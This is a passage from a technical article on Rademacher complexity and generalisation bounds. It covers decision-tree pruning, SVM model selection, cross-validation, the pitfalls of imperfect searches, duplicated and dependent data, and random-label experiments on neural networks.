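3. Prune the tree, which means replacing some of its branches with single answers, so that it makes as few mistakes as possible on the pruning set.
4. Relabel the pruning set at random, and prune the original tree again to measure how well its prunings fit random labels.

The hypothesis class consists of all prunings of the first tree. This class doesn't depend on the pruning set, so the usual theorem applies to that set. The reduced error pruning algorithm finds the best pruning exactly, in time proportional to the size of the problem, and computing the penalty takes only two more runs.

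The resulting bounds were tighter than bounds that ignore the source of the data, but on every data set they were well above the bounds from a separate test set. In *Selective Rademacher Penalization and Reduced Error Pruning of Decision Trees*, Kääriäinen, Malinen and Elomaa (2004) added a version that considers only prunings that are accurate on the growing set, and again obtained informative bounds on real data. In this work the penalty only gives an error bound for the tree that the pruning algorithm picks, and doesn't affect which tree it picks.

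Kääriäinen also used the penalty to decide how much data to collect, doubling the sample until the penalty fell below a chosen level. For trees with two levels of questions on census data, this took about 60,000 cases, compared with about 2,623,000 for a formula based on the VC dimension. A rule of thumb that stops adding data when more no longer helps needed only about 8,000, even though it was used for the harder task of growing full trees.

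### Support vector machines with few samples

A support vector machine has a setting that balances a wide margin between the two groups against mistakes on the training data. Users normally choose this setting by cross-validation. In *Maximal Discrepancy Vs. Rademacher Complexity for Error Estimation*, Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2011) instead chose it with the two complexity estimates. They trained on 10 to 100 images and tested on thousands of others.

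Neither estimate was better overall. With 100 training images, the machines chosen by maximal discrepancy got 0.5% of test cases wrong when telling handwritten zeros from ones, against 0.6% for random signs. On the harder task of recognising pedestrians, the error rates were 25.7% for maximal discrepancy and 24.6% for random signs. Maximal discrepancy does well on easy problems because it keeps half of the true labels. In a toy problem with ten cases, it added 28.6 percentage points to the training error when a simple rule separated the two labels perfectly, and 39.0 points when the labels were unrelated to the cases. Random signs added 37.5 points in both situations.

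These figures leave out the confidence term, which for ten cases would be well above 1. Anguita and colleagues accept that such bounds are too loose to estimate the error in practice, and use them only to compare settings.

They also tried dividing the sample into two halves that were as similar as possible. This lowers the penalty, because rules then tend to have similar errors on both halves. For maximal discrepancy, the test error with 100 pedestrian images fell from 25.7% to 20.7%, but with ten images it rose from 24.9% to 28.6%. The usual proof requires random halves, so it doesn't cover this version.

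None of these tests included cross-validation, but a later survey with experiments by the same researchers did. In *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Model Selection* (2012), Anguita, Ghio and colleagues report that their approach can outperform cross-validation, leave-one-out and the bootstrap when there are few samples with many measurements each, as with microarrays. In *Rademacher Complexity and Structural Risk Minimization* (2012), Oneto, Anguita and colleagues report a similar advantage on human gene-expression data. Both results come from one group at the University of Genoa, which also had to modify the support vector machine to make the estimates computable, so confirmation from other researchers would be valuable.

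When gene data cover thousands of genes but only a few dozen patients, flat boundaries can usually fit any labels, so R̂(H) is 1 whichever genes the class uses. The penalty can then only rank classes that are restricted in some other way, such as by a limit on the size of the weights.

### The case for cross-validation

Cross-validation usually divides the sample into five or ten parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. It estimates the error of the fitting procedure directly, so the user doesn't have to define a hypothesis class or find its best rule. It also works for any measure of error.

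Arlot and Celisse (2010), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, attribute the popularity of cross-validation to its simplicity and apparent universality. The ideal penalty is the gap for the rule the learner picks, and they point out that a penalty based on the worst gap in the class must be at least as large. Local complexity brings the penalty closer to the ideal, but the penalty is still too large and depends on unknown constants. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) likewise favours testing predictions on data not used for fitting, because this requires weaker assumptions and applies more widely.

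Blanchard and Massart, theorists who work on penalties, were frank about the competing methods in their 2007 *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, a response to a lecture by Koltchinskii: "Hold-out is our nemesis for theory, as is cross-validation for practice."

Held-out data are hard to beat even when we want a guarantee. Suppose we have 10,000 cases and want a bound on one finished rule's error that holds with 95% confidence. If we train on 9,000 cases and test on the other 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.039 to the test error, however complex the class is. If we train on all 10,000 and use one draw of random signs, we add a confidence term of 0.037 and the estimated complexity to the training error. The training error is lower than the test error, but usually by less than the complexity. Random signs therefore give a tighter bound only if the complexity is close to the gap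 between training and test error, or if the extra 1,000 training cases improve the rule noticeably.

### The constants that people leave out

Lozano's penalty is roughly half what the theory requires, because his selection rule omits the factor of 2 in the theorem he cites. He also leaves out the term for searching among classes. Magdon-Ismail observes that users ignore this term in practice.

A smaller penalty is worth trying because the full penalty is twice as large as it should be for coin-toss labels, and too large a penalty favours classes that are too simple.

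Halving can also make the penalty too small. Blanchard and Massart consider how far the lowest training error in a class falls below the training error of the rule with the lowest true error in that class. A penalty smaller than this difference doesn't offset the overfitting, so the method tends to pick the largest classes. The best penalty is about twice the difference. They add that users can estimate this minimum penalty from the data, for example by lowering the penalty until the method suddenly picks a very large class. Doubling the estimate gives a penalty that doesn't rely on constants from a worst-case theorem.

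A sum with a reduced penalty is no longer an upper bound on the true error, even if it ranks the classes well. Leaving out the search term has a similar effect. If the bound for each of 20 classes fails with probability 5%, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 100%.

Users can get the guarantee back by choosing a class with any penalty they like and then calculating the full bound for that class, allowing each of the 20 classes a failure probability of 0.25%. With 10,000 cases and one draw per class, this raises the confidence term from 0.037 to 0.052.

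### When a complexity estimate still helps

With 40 cases, a learner who holds out ten has only 30 for training, and the error rate on those ten has a standard deviation of 0.14 if the true error is 0.25. Cross-validation tests on all 40 but still trains each rule on fewer. With a complexity estimate, the learner can use all 40 both to train the rules and to compare them. Koltchinskii's *Rejoinder* (2007) includes the problem of splitting small samples among its reasons to keep studying penalties, along with the difficulty of applying cross-validation to independent cases that don't all come from the same source. On small samples, the advantage is only in choosing a model, since the confidence term for 40 cases is 0.58, which is too large for a useful bound on the error rate.

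Researchers have continued to work on methods that avoid splitting the data. *Muddling Labels for Regularization, a novel approach to generalization* (Lounici, Meziani and Riu, 2021) develops a criterion for linear regression that measures a model's tendency to overfit without a validation set. *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (2026) mentions Rademacher penalties as a way to choose models, but still cites Lozano's experiment and the theorem by Bartlett and colleagues, both more than twenty years old.

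A complexity estimate also has an advantage when the guarantee must cover every hypothesis at once. In pattern mining, for example, the user wants accurate frequencies for all the patterns. Or a doctor might reject the most accurate rule because it requires an expensive test, and search the class for a cheaper one. The bound from random signs covers whichever rule the doctor chooses. A held-out sample can cover a list of rules drawn up in advance, and for 1,000 rules and 1,000 held-out cases the allowance is only 0.070. But that allowance no longer applies if the doctor keeps adjusting the rule after seeing its results on the held-out cases.

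## When does the estimate mislead?

The theorem uses the best fit that any rule in H achieves on random labels, but a program can only report the best fit it finds. If the search stops before finding the best fit, the estimate is too low. Suppose the best rule would match 80% of random labels, and the search only finds one that matches 65%. The complexity is 0.6, but the program reports 0.3. With 10,000 cases, the user would conclude that a rule with no training errors has a true error of at most 0.34, when the theorem only guarantees that it is at most 0.64.

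A low estimate can mean that the class is small or that the search failed to find the hypothesis that best fits the random labels, and you can't tell which from the output. Averaging over more relabellings reduces the Monte Carlo error but not the error from a poor search.

A poor search on the real labels gives the learner a rule with a higher training error than necessary, but the bound still holds for that rule because it holds for every rule in H. If computing time is short, it is therefore safer to search less thoroughly on the real labels than on the random ones.

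### Searching the same subset every time

Bartlett and colleagues give a partial reply in their discussion of maximal discrepancy. If a program misses the best rule in H because it always searches the same part of H, the theorem still applies. That part is itself a hypothesis class, the program finds the best rule in it, and the learner's final rule belongs to it. For example, a program might consider only whole-number cut-offs, or only the trees on a list that the user generated before seeing the sample.

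Most programs that stop early don't work like this. A program that grows a tree one question at a time, or keeps adjusting a rule to remove mistakes, uses the labels to pick each step, so different labels take it to different parts of H. Neural network training also works this way.

The proof then fails at the swapping step. Exchanging real cases with their ghost twins leaves the average maximum unchanged only if the maximum is over the same rules before and after. A guarantee would have to cover the whole set of rules the program could reach with any labels, but the estimate only measures how well the program fits the labels that led it to each part of that set. An extreme case is the program described earlier, which memorises the sample only if more than 80 of 100 labels are +1.

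### Why a better program may not exist

A *halfspace* is a rule that labels points +1 on one side of a flat boundary and −1 on the other. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that it can be NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels 51% of a sample correctly, even if a rule of the form "label +1 if all these features are present" gets 99% right. Such a rule is itself a halfspace, so the best correlation is at least 0.98. But unless every NP problem has an efficient solution, no efficient program can always find a halfspace with a correlation of even 0.02.

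This result concerns the worst possible labels, and coin-toss labels might be easier. Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, study a task that involves coin tosses. A program receives a labelled sample and must answer "structure" if the labels come from a source where some rule in the class reaches a set correlation with them, and "noise" if they are coin tosses. In each case, it must be right at least two thirds of the time. A program that could reliably compute the best correlation would solve this task, given a sample large enough to keep the complexity low.

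Kothari and Livni prove that any efficient solution can be turned into an efficient learner for the class. They replace the m real labels with coin tosses one at a time. By the end, the probability of the answer "structure" has fallen from at least 2/3 to at most 1/3, so at some step it falls by at least 1/(3m). At that step, the answer depends slightly on whether one case has its real label, so putting a new case in that position and trying both labels predicts the new case's label slightly better than chance. Boosting, a standard technique, combines many such predictions into an accurate rule. If the original task needs m cases, the learner needs on the order of m³.

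So if no efficient algorithm can learn a class, none can certify from a reasonable amount of data that the class fits random labels poorly. This is probably true of halfspaces with many inputs when the labels are noisy. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) shows that, if certain random logical formulas are hard to refute, no efficient learner can guarantee an error within a constant factor of the best halfspace's, even if it may return other kinds of rules.

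### Testing the search

These results don't rule out a good search on a particular data set, and the user can catch some bad searches by planting an answer. The user picks a rule from H, labels the sample with it, and flips 20% of those labels at random. The planted rule then has a correlation of about 0.6 with the labels, so a search that returns 0.4 has missed it. A search that passes this test might still fail on random labels, where there may be no rule that fits much better than the others.

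Another option is to run the program on artificial data where theorists know roughly what to expect. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues, 2019) uses methods that physicists developed for disordered magnets. If each mistake counts as one unit of energy, the rule that best fits random labels is the state of lowest energy, which physicists had been calculating for decades. For halfspaces through the origin and inputs drawn from a bell curve, a rule can fit random labels perfectly up to about two cases per input. Beyond that, the complexity falls roughly like one over the square root of the number of cases per input.

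With 100 inputs and 150 cases, a good search should therefore find a perfect fit nearly every time. With 1,000 cases, a simple formula called Hebb's rule, which multiplies each case's inputs by its label and adds up the results across cases, achieves a correlation of about 0.25, so a search that does worse has failed to find the best fit.

### Exact searches that skip most of the class

Some classes have enough structure that a search can find the exact maximum without examining every member. *MCRapper* uses the fact that adding a product to a shopping pattern can only reduce the number of baskets that contain it. Suppose bread and milk occur together in 60 baskets, of which 32 have a positive random sign and 28 a negative one, so the pattern's score, the sum of the signs, is 4. Any larger pattern that includes both products can score at most 32, which happens if it keeps all the positive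 baskets and loses all the negative ones. If the program has already found a pattern that scores 35, it can skip every larger pattern containing bread and milk without missing the maximum.

When even this takes too long, a hybrid version searches only the patterns above a chosen frequency and uses a formula to bound the rest. The result may be too high, but with high probability it isn't too low. The user may choose the frequency after seeing the sample, but not after seeing the random signs.

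### Formulas that err on the high side

If no exact search is available, an upper bound on the complexity keeps the guarantee valid. The simplest is *Massart's lemma*, which needs only the number N of labellings that the class can produce on the sample:

R̂(H) ≤ √(2 ln N/n).

To see why, let Z be the signed sum for one labelling. For any positive number λ, the average of exp(λZ) is at most exp(λ²n/2). The exponential of the largest of N sums is at most the sum of all N exponentials, so the average largest sum is at most (ln N)/λ + λn/2. Choosing λ to minimize this bound gives √(2n ln N), and dividing by n gives the formula.

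For one-sided thresholds on 100 cases, the lemma gives an upper bound of 0.30, about twice the exact complexity of 0.15. For single-gene rules on 20 profiles with 6,000 genes, it gives 1.11, which is useless because complexity can't exceed 1. The bound still holds if N is overcounted, so a count based on the VC dimension also works, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* gives a bound of this kind. For halfspaces through the origin with 100 inputs and 1,000 cases, the lemma gives 0.80. Hebb's rule gives a lower bound of 0.25 when the inputs follow a bell curve, so the complexity is then known to lie between 0.25 and 0.80 without any search.

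For linear functions, a program can compute the best correlation directly. Let H contain all functions h(x) = w·x whose weight vector w has length at most B. The signed sum is then w·(Σσᵢxᵢ), which is largest when w has length B and points in the same direction as Σσᵢxᵢ. The best correlation for one set of signs is therefore B/n times the length of Σσᵢxᵢ.

To average over the signs, we use the fact that an average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. The squared length is the sum of σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. For two different cases, the product of the signs averages 0, so only the terms with i = j remain:

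R̂(H) ≤ (B/n)√(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²).

If no input is longer than X, this is at most BX/√n. The first formula is at most √2 times the true value. Bartlett and Mendelson prove the same bound for kernel methods, which replace xᵢ·xⱼ with another measure of similarity k(xᵢ, xⱼ), so ‖xᵢ‖² becomes k(xᵢ, xᵢ).

These functions give numbers instead of ±1 answers, and the formula doesn't bound the complexity of the halfspaces they define, because shrinking w makes the numbers smaller without changing any answer. Bartlett and Mendelson therefore replace the training error with a *margin cost*. It is 1 for a case on the wrong side of the boundary, and on the right side it falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the size of the output grows from 0 to γ, then stays at 0. With the constants now standard, the true error is at most the average margin cost plus 2R̂(H)/γ and the usual confidence term. For 10,000 cases, B = X = 1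 and γ = 0.2, the complexity term is at most 0.10 and the confidence term is 0.041.

Some formulas are less useful. An older margin bound, which Bartlett and colleagues include because it is easy to compute, has a leading constant of 27.18. Even when the margin is as large as the longest input, the bound's main term doesn't fall below 0.5 until there are about 800,000 cases.

### Enlarging the class to make the search easier

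Adding rules to a class never lowers its complexity, so we can get an upper bound by replacing H with a larger class that is easier to search, called a *relaxation*. Many relaxations are convex, meaning they contain every weighted average of their members. Adding these averages to H doesn't raise the complexity, but it doesn't make the search easier either, so a useful relaxation usually has to add other rules too.

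The functions that a relaxation adds to the class can inflate the estimate. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014) presents two relaxations for finding the best hidden unit in a neural network. With n examples and d inputs, the upper bound on their complexity falls only like n^(−1/d) when d is greater than two. With ten inputs, 1,000 times as much data would halve this bound, whereas it would reduce a bound that falls like 1/√n by a factor of about 32.

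*Noisy Tensor Completion via the Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy* (2015) is more successful at filling in the missing entries of a three-way table. It uses a series of relaxations, where tighter ones require more computation, and bounds their complexity with methods for refuting random logical formulas. It also shows that a much better relaxation would give far better refutation algorithms than any now known.

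For linear functions with extra constraints, *Generalization Bounds for Learning with Linear, Polygonal, Quadratic and Conic Side Knowledge* (2014) uses *duality*, which pairs the maximization problem with a second, minimization problem. Every permitted solution of the second problem gives a value at least as large as the maximum, so if the program stops early, its answer is too high rather than too low.

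*Online Learning* (2019) derives an upper bound on R̂(H) from a learner that predicts one case at a time. The learner's *regret* is the best fixed function's total score minus the learner's. If the labels are random signs, the learner can't predict them better than chance, so its total score is 0 on average. The best function's total score is therefore, on average, no more than any guaranteed limit on the regret, and dividing that limit by n gives the bound.

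### Copies in the data

Duplicate cases in the sample can also make the estimate too low, even if the search is perfect. Suppose a class can memorise the label of every distinct case, and the sample contains 50 distinct cases, each listed twice. If all 100 entries get independent signs, the two copies of a case get the same sign half the time, and some rule matches both. When the copies get opposite signs, every rule matches one and misses the other, because it gives both the same answer, so the pair adds 0 to the score. The estimate therefore averages 0.5, although the class can memorise every case in the sample. Giving both copies of each case the same random sign restores the correct value of 1.

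More copies make the error worse. Suppose 1,000 records each appear ten times. If every copy gets its own random sign, the estimate is 0.25 and the confidence term for 10,000 cases is 0.041, so the user concludes that a rule with no training errors has a true error of at most 0.29. The rule may have memorised 1,000 labels and predict new cases no better than a coin toss. When copies of a record share a sign, the complexity is 1, and the confidence term for 1,000 independent cases is 0.13.

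Less flexible classes have the same problem. If 100 different numbers each appear twice, one-sided thresholds get a complexity of 0.10 when every copy has an independent sign, compared with 0.15 when both copies of a number share a sign.

Swapping points with their ghost twins fails here again. If we swapped one copy and left the other in place, the pair would be split between the two samples, which could never happen in real data. Only whole pairs can be swapped, so each pair needs a single coin flip.

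Identical entries aren't always copies, however. If 10,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions, many will give the same answers, but each person is still an independent draw with their own label, so it is correct to give each one an independent random sign. The lower complexity is real, because a rule that must make the same prediction for everyone with the same answers can't memorise their separate labels.

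### Repeated measurements, time series and maps

Scans of one patient are similar but not identical, and they aren't independent draws even if the patients are. Only whole patients can be swapped with their counterparts in the ghost sample, so the user should toss one coin per patient and, on tails, flip the true labels of all that patient's scans. If those true labels are all the same, the scans all get the same random label. If they differ, for example because some scans come from before a relapse and others from after it, the estimate depends partly on the true labels. When every patient has the same number of scans, the n in the confidence term is the number of patients.

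A time series has no such natural groups, since each day may depend on the day before. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, assume that the series is *stationary* (its distribution doesn't change over time) and that the influence of the past fades. They measure this influence by a coefficient β(*a*), which describes how much knowing the past can change the probabilities of events *a* steps later.

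The proof cuts the series into 2μ blocks of length a and separates the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones, which leaves a gap of length a between neighbouring blocks in each group. It then replaces the blocks with independent ones and increases the failure probability to allow for the difference. The usual argument then works with one random sign per block.

For 0–1 loss, the final bound adds two terms to the training error. The first is the complexity of H on μ observations, one from every other block. The second is 3√(ln(4/δ′)/(2μ)), where δ′ = δ − 4(μ − 1)β(a). The theorem applies only if δ′ is positive.

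Shorter blocks reduce the confidence term but require the dependence between observations to fade faster. With 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, blocks of 50 leave μ = 100 and a confidence term of at least 0.44, about what 100 independent cases would give. Blocks of 5 reduce the term to about 0.14, but only if β(5) is below about 0.0000125. Users rarely know β(a), so the guarantee depends on an assumption about how fast dependence fades.

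If the influence of one case on later ones fades slowly, the bound shrinks slowly too. Mohri and Rostamizadeh work out the rate for kernel methods when β(a), which measures the dependence between cases a steps apart, falls as a power of a. If it falls like 1/a², the slowest-shrinking term in the bound falls like n^(−1/8), where n is the sample size. Halving that term takes 256 times as much data, compared with four times for independent cases.

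Random observation times can avoid the problem of dependent data. *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism--AI Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats a system's path as fixed and assumes that it is observed at independent random times. The observations are then independent draws from that path, even though its successive states depend on one another. The guarantee covers other random times on the same path, but not another path or the period after the observations end.

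Nearby points on a map also tend to be alike. Mohri and Rostamizadeh's theorem covers only sequences, but by the same reasoning, one could divide the map into tiles and give all the points in a tile the same sign. The tiles should be wider than the distance over which places resemble each other. Points on either side of a border may still be related, so a more careful user would keep only every second tile in each direction.

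In all these examples, using ordinary coin flips means counting related observations as separate evidence. This usually makes the estimated complexity and the confidence term too low.

### Choosing the class after seeing the data

The proof assumes that H does not depend on the sample. If the user chooses H using the labels, swapping a case with its counterpart in the ghost sample can change H as well as the sample, and the estimate is usually too low.

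Suppose 20 profiles each contain independent random measurements for 6,000 genes, and ten profiles carry each of two labels. A researcher picks the gene whose best cut-off fits the labels most closely, then estimates complexity by shuffling the labels and refitting the cut-off on that gene alone. The average best correlation is 0.34. It rises to 0.88 if the researcher chooses again among all 6,000 genes after every shuffle. The chosen rule has an average training error of 0.06 and a true error of 0.5, so the average gap between them is 0.44, well above the first estimate of 0.34.

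The theorem can also fail if the user looks at the cases in the sample to choose the class, even without seeing their labels. Suppose every correct label is +1, and the user defines a class with one rule, which predicts +1 on the cases in the sample and −1 everywhere else. The class's complexity and the rule's training error are both 0, but if cases never repeat, the rule's true error is 1.

The simplest remedy is to define H so that it includes every rule the whole analysis could have produced. Another is to choose the class on one part of the data and estimate its complexity on the rest, as Kääriäinen did with decision trees. A third is to assume that the class is stable, meaning that changing a few cases changes it only slightly. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) applies this assumption to the set of rules that a training program passes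 through on its way to the final one. This set depends on the data, but the Rademacher argument can still work if someone shows that the program is stable in this sense.

### Losses without a limit

Squared error and many other losses have no upper limit, so a single case can change the result by any amount and McDiarmid's inequality doesn't apply. Symmetrization, which swaps cases with their twins in a second sample, still works if the expected loss exists. Ordinary classification error doesn't have this problem because 0–1 loss is at most 1.

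Suppose a rule's loss is 0 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 10,000 in the other one, so its true average loss is 10. About 90% of samples of 100 cases contain no large loss. In those samples, the training loss and every signed sum are 0, so there is no evidence that a large loss is possible. A user who bases the confidence term on the largest loss in the sample will get a bound that is far too low. In the remaining samples, a single case can dominate the signed sums and make the estimated complexity much too high.

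If very large losses are exponentially rare, other inequalities can replace McDiarmid's. Otherwise, the user can cap the loss, but the guarantee then covers only the capped loss, whose average may be much lower than the original's.

Capping the loss also makes the search harder, because the problem becomes non-convex and a program can get stuck at a rule that beats similar rules but may not be the best overall. In *Maximal Discrepancy for Support Vector Machines*, Anguita, Ghio and Ridella (2011) note that maximal discrepancy requires a bounded loss, whereas support vector machines use an unbounded one. They developed a way to apply maximal discrepancy rigorously while keeping the original support vector machine framework.

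### Cases from a different source

The proof replaces future cases with a ghost sample from the same source as the training data, and this step fails if the source changes. The complexity estimate is still correct for the old source, but the bound may be too low for new cases. If 80% of future cases come from the old source and 20% are of a kind it never produced, the true error can be up to 0.2 higher than the bound.

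Sometimes this difference adds a term to the bound. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) studies language models that solve a problem in several written steps. A Rademacher bound on the steps can cover a new problem that combines familiar kinds of steps, but it needs an additional term for each step if the data for the steps come from a different source.

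A hypothesis class may have a different complexity on new cases that look different from the old ones, but random labels can't reveal a change in how cases are really labelled. Suppose a second hospital sees the same kinds of patients but defines an aggressive tumour differently. Fair coin flips give the same complexity for both hospitals, so only labelled cases from the second hospital can show that a rule learned at the first fails there.

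### Checking a study

A reader can check a published estimate with these questions:

1. **Could the analysis have ended with a rule outside H?** Include the choice of measurements, settings and type of model. If so, the estimate is probably too low.
2. **Did the search find the best fit?** An exact search or a search of one fixed subset is fine. If the search followed the labels, treat the result as a lower limit on the complexity, and look for a test with planted rules.
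3. **Does the number come from a formula or a relaxation?** Then it is an upper limit, and a high value doesn't prove that the class is flexible.
4. **What are the independent units?** Look for duplicates, repeated patients, and neighbours in time or space. Each unit should have one sign, and the confidence term should count units instead of rows.
5. **How did the researchers produce the random labels?** If they shuffled very unbalanced labels, the estimate may be too high. They should also have kept every draw and reported how many they made.
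6. **Does the loss have a known upper limit?** The largest loss in the sample isn't one.
7. **Where will people use the rule?** If it is for new patients, another hospital or a later year, look for a test on labelled cases from there.

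## What do random labels show about neural networks?

A neural network passes each case through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them. The usual method is *stochastic gradient descent*, which takes a small batch of cases, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error on them, and repeats. Large networks often have more weights than training cases and still predict new cases well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used random labels to test how flexible such networks are.

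### Fitting 50,000 random labels

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues gave every training image a random class and trained several standard networks on the relabeled images, with the same settings as for the true labels. The table compares the results for true and random labels when the networks were trained without any of the usual safeguards against overfitting.

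| Network | Weights (millions) | Training error, random labels | Test error after training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 0% | 14% |
| Small Alexnet | 1.39 | 0.2% | 24% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 | 0% | 48% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 | 0.7% | 49% |

Guessing gives a test error of 90%. All four networks also fit the true labels perfectly, so their training error was practically the same whether or not there was anything to learn. Training took only slightly longer on random labels.

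The result was similar on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fit 95% of the random labels. Trained on the true labels, it classified 60% of the test images correctly without safeguards against overfitting and 78% with them, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fit every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently learned what remained of the real pattern and memorised the random labels.

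The safeguards didn't prevent memorisation either. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. With both in use, the ImageNet network still fit 91% of the random labels. (There was one exception, since Alexnet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.)

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different cases with d inputs each. The network combines each case's inputs into a single number, so that the cases lie in order on a line. Each hidden unit outputs 0 up to some point on the line, and its output rises steadily after that. For each case, there is one unit whose output starts to rise just before it. The first unit's outgoing weight can be set to give the first case its label, the second unit's weight to correct the second case without affecting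 the first, and so on. For the CIFAR-10 images, which the experiment cropped to 2,352 inputs each, 102,352 weights are enough.

### A bound of 102%

R̂(H) is defined for rules with two possible answers, and Zhang and colleagues note that neural networks also fit random labels in related two-class problems, so they expect R̂(H) to be about 1. An imperfect search for the best-fitting rule can't have made this estimate too high.

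For 50,000 cases and 95% confidence, the theorem then limits the true error of a rule with no training errors to 0 + 1 + 0.018, or about 102%. This limit is uninformative because no rule's error can exceed 100%.

The theorem's bound is pessimistic because it has to cover every rule in H, including rules that are right on all the training images and wrong on all the test images. We could produce such a rule by adding the test images to the training set with wrong labels and training a network to fit everything. We still need to explain why stochastic gradient descent doesn't pick one of these rules when the labels are real.

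### Keeping only the rules that training picks

One reply is to use a smaller class, containing only the rules that training picks when the labels are real. Training on random labels may produce rules that training on real labels never would, so perhaps a bound for the smaller class would be small.

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives an example in which even this bound gives no useful guarantee. Each case has a short first part, which determines the label, and a long second part, which is pure noise. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at 0 and takes one gradient step for each training case. Its output is the sum of the contributions from the first part and the noise. The table shows both contributions multiplied by the true label, so a positive total means a correct answer. Its figures are for 1,000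 times as many noise values as training cases.

| Case | First part | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training case | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New case | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training case with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The noise contributes so much on a training case because the weights contain a copy of that case's noise. The copies hardly matter on a new case, and the classifier gets only about 0.004% of new cases wrong. But if we reverse the sign of every noise value in the training sample, it gets all of those cases wrong.

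This reversed sample is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform bound may ignore a small share of unlucky samples, but it must ignore the same ones for every rule. If it ignores up to a quarter of all samples, at least half of all samples remain together with their reversed versions. For nearly all of these pairs, the rule learned from one sample has a true error near 0 but an error of 100% on the other sample. The largest difference between true error and sample error is therefore close to 1, even though every rule in the reduced class predicts almost perfectly.

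We can see what random labels would show here by reversing the noise in some of the cases. The rule learned from the altered sample gets exactly those cases wrong in the original sample. The reduced class can therefore produce every labelling of the sample, and its Rademacher complexity is practically 1. A margin bound based on the size of the weights doesn't help, because the length of the weight vector grows like √n. This growth cancels the usual benefit of more data, so the complexity term stays at about 1.9.

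But all these differences are in the harmless direction, because the rule looks much worse on the reversed sample than it really is. The generalisation gap never exceeds about 0.004% for any rule in the class. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result applies only to bounds that limit the difference in both directions, but say that existing tools are hard to make one-sided. Rademacher complexity is an example, because reversing all the random signs doesn't change it.

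They found the same effect in a trained network. The data were points in 1,000 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. As the sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell roughly like 1/√n. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, although it had not been trained to do so.

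Published bounds for deep networks can also get worse with more data. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using one image per gradient step. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while two of the bounds rose by a factor of almost 5. The bounds depend on how far the weights move during training, and this distance grew with the sample. Larger batches reduced the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence can work for networks trained with an explicit safeguard such as weight decay.

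### Bounding a different rule

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that the theory can still help if we apply it to a different rule. They replace the learned rule h with a *surrogate* Q, which behaves similarly but comes from a less flexible class. The gap of h is then the sum of three parts:

1. the true error of h minus the true error of Q,
2. the generalisation gap of Q,
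3. the training error of Q minus the training error of h.

Uniform convergence only has to bound the second part. In the example with noise, Q could be the classifier without its noise weights. Q then makes no mistakes and has very few parameters, so all three parts are small.

Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated this approach. In their view, a bound for the simplified classifier doesn't fully explain why the original one predicts well. The first part of the sum still needs its own argument, which has to account for the noise weights.

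Negrea and colleagues make the first part exactly zero on average. They randomly redraw some of the information in the training sample, retrain, and let Q be the resulting random rule. The redrawn sample has the same distribution as the original, so the average true error doesn't change, but Q depends less on the particular sample.

They apply this to an artificial problem in which each case is a string of 0s and 1s. The *opposite* of a string has every digit changed. The learned rule is wrong only on strings that are not in the sample but whose opposites are. When the strings are long, these are very rare, so the rule's true error is tiny. But a rule learned from the opposites of the sample would get almost the whole sample wrong, so uniform convergence fails as before.

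We then redraw the first k digits of each training string. The surrogate errs on an opposite string only if the redrawn digits match it, which has probability about 1/2ᵏ. With 1,000 strings of 100 digits and k = 20, the bound on the original rule's average gap is 1.4%.

Negrea and colleagues point out that a useful surrogate has to lie between redrawing everything and redrawing nothing, which are both tautologies. If we redraw everything, Q no longer depends on the sample, and the third part of the sum is the gap we wanted to bound. If we redraw nothing, Q is h, and we still have the original problem.

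Their reply shows that a failure of uniform convergence for the learned rules needn't be the end of the matter. It is less convincing as an explanation of real networks. In the problem with strings, they could already calculate that every rule had a small true error. Their other example is linear regression, where the surrogate is a fit to the labels without noise, and nobody who has only the data can compute that. (They also had to correct this example later, because a theorem lacked a condition.)

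### Mixing random labels into the training data

A network that *can* memorise random labels may not have done so by the time training stops. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, turn this into a bound on the true error. The method needs some extra cases without labels:

1. Give the unlabelled cases random labels.
2. Train on these cases and the correctly labelled ones together.
3. Measure the training error separately on the two groups.

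Suppose there are two classes, and the final rule disagrees with 5% of the labels in the correctly labelled data and 48% of the labels in the randomly labelled data. About half of the random labels are correct by chance, and the rule should disagree with about 5% of those too. To reach 48% overall, it must disagree with about 91% of the incorrect labels, which, with only two classes, means it classifies those cases correctly.

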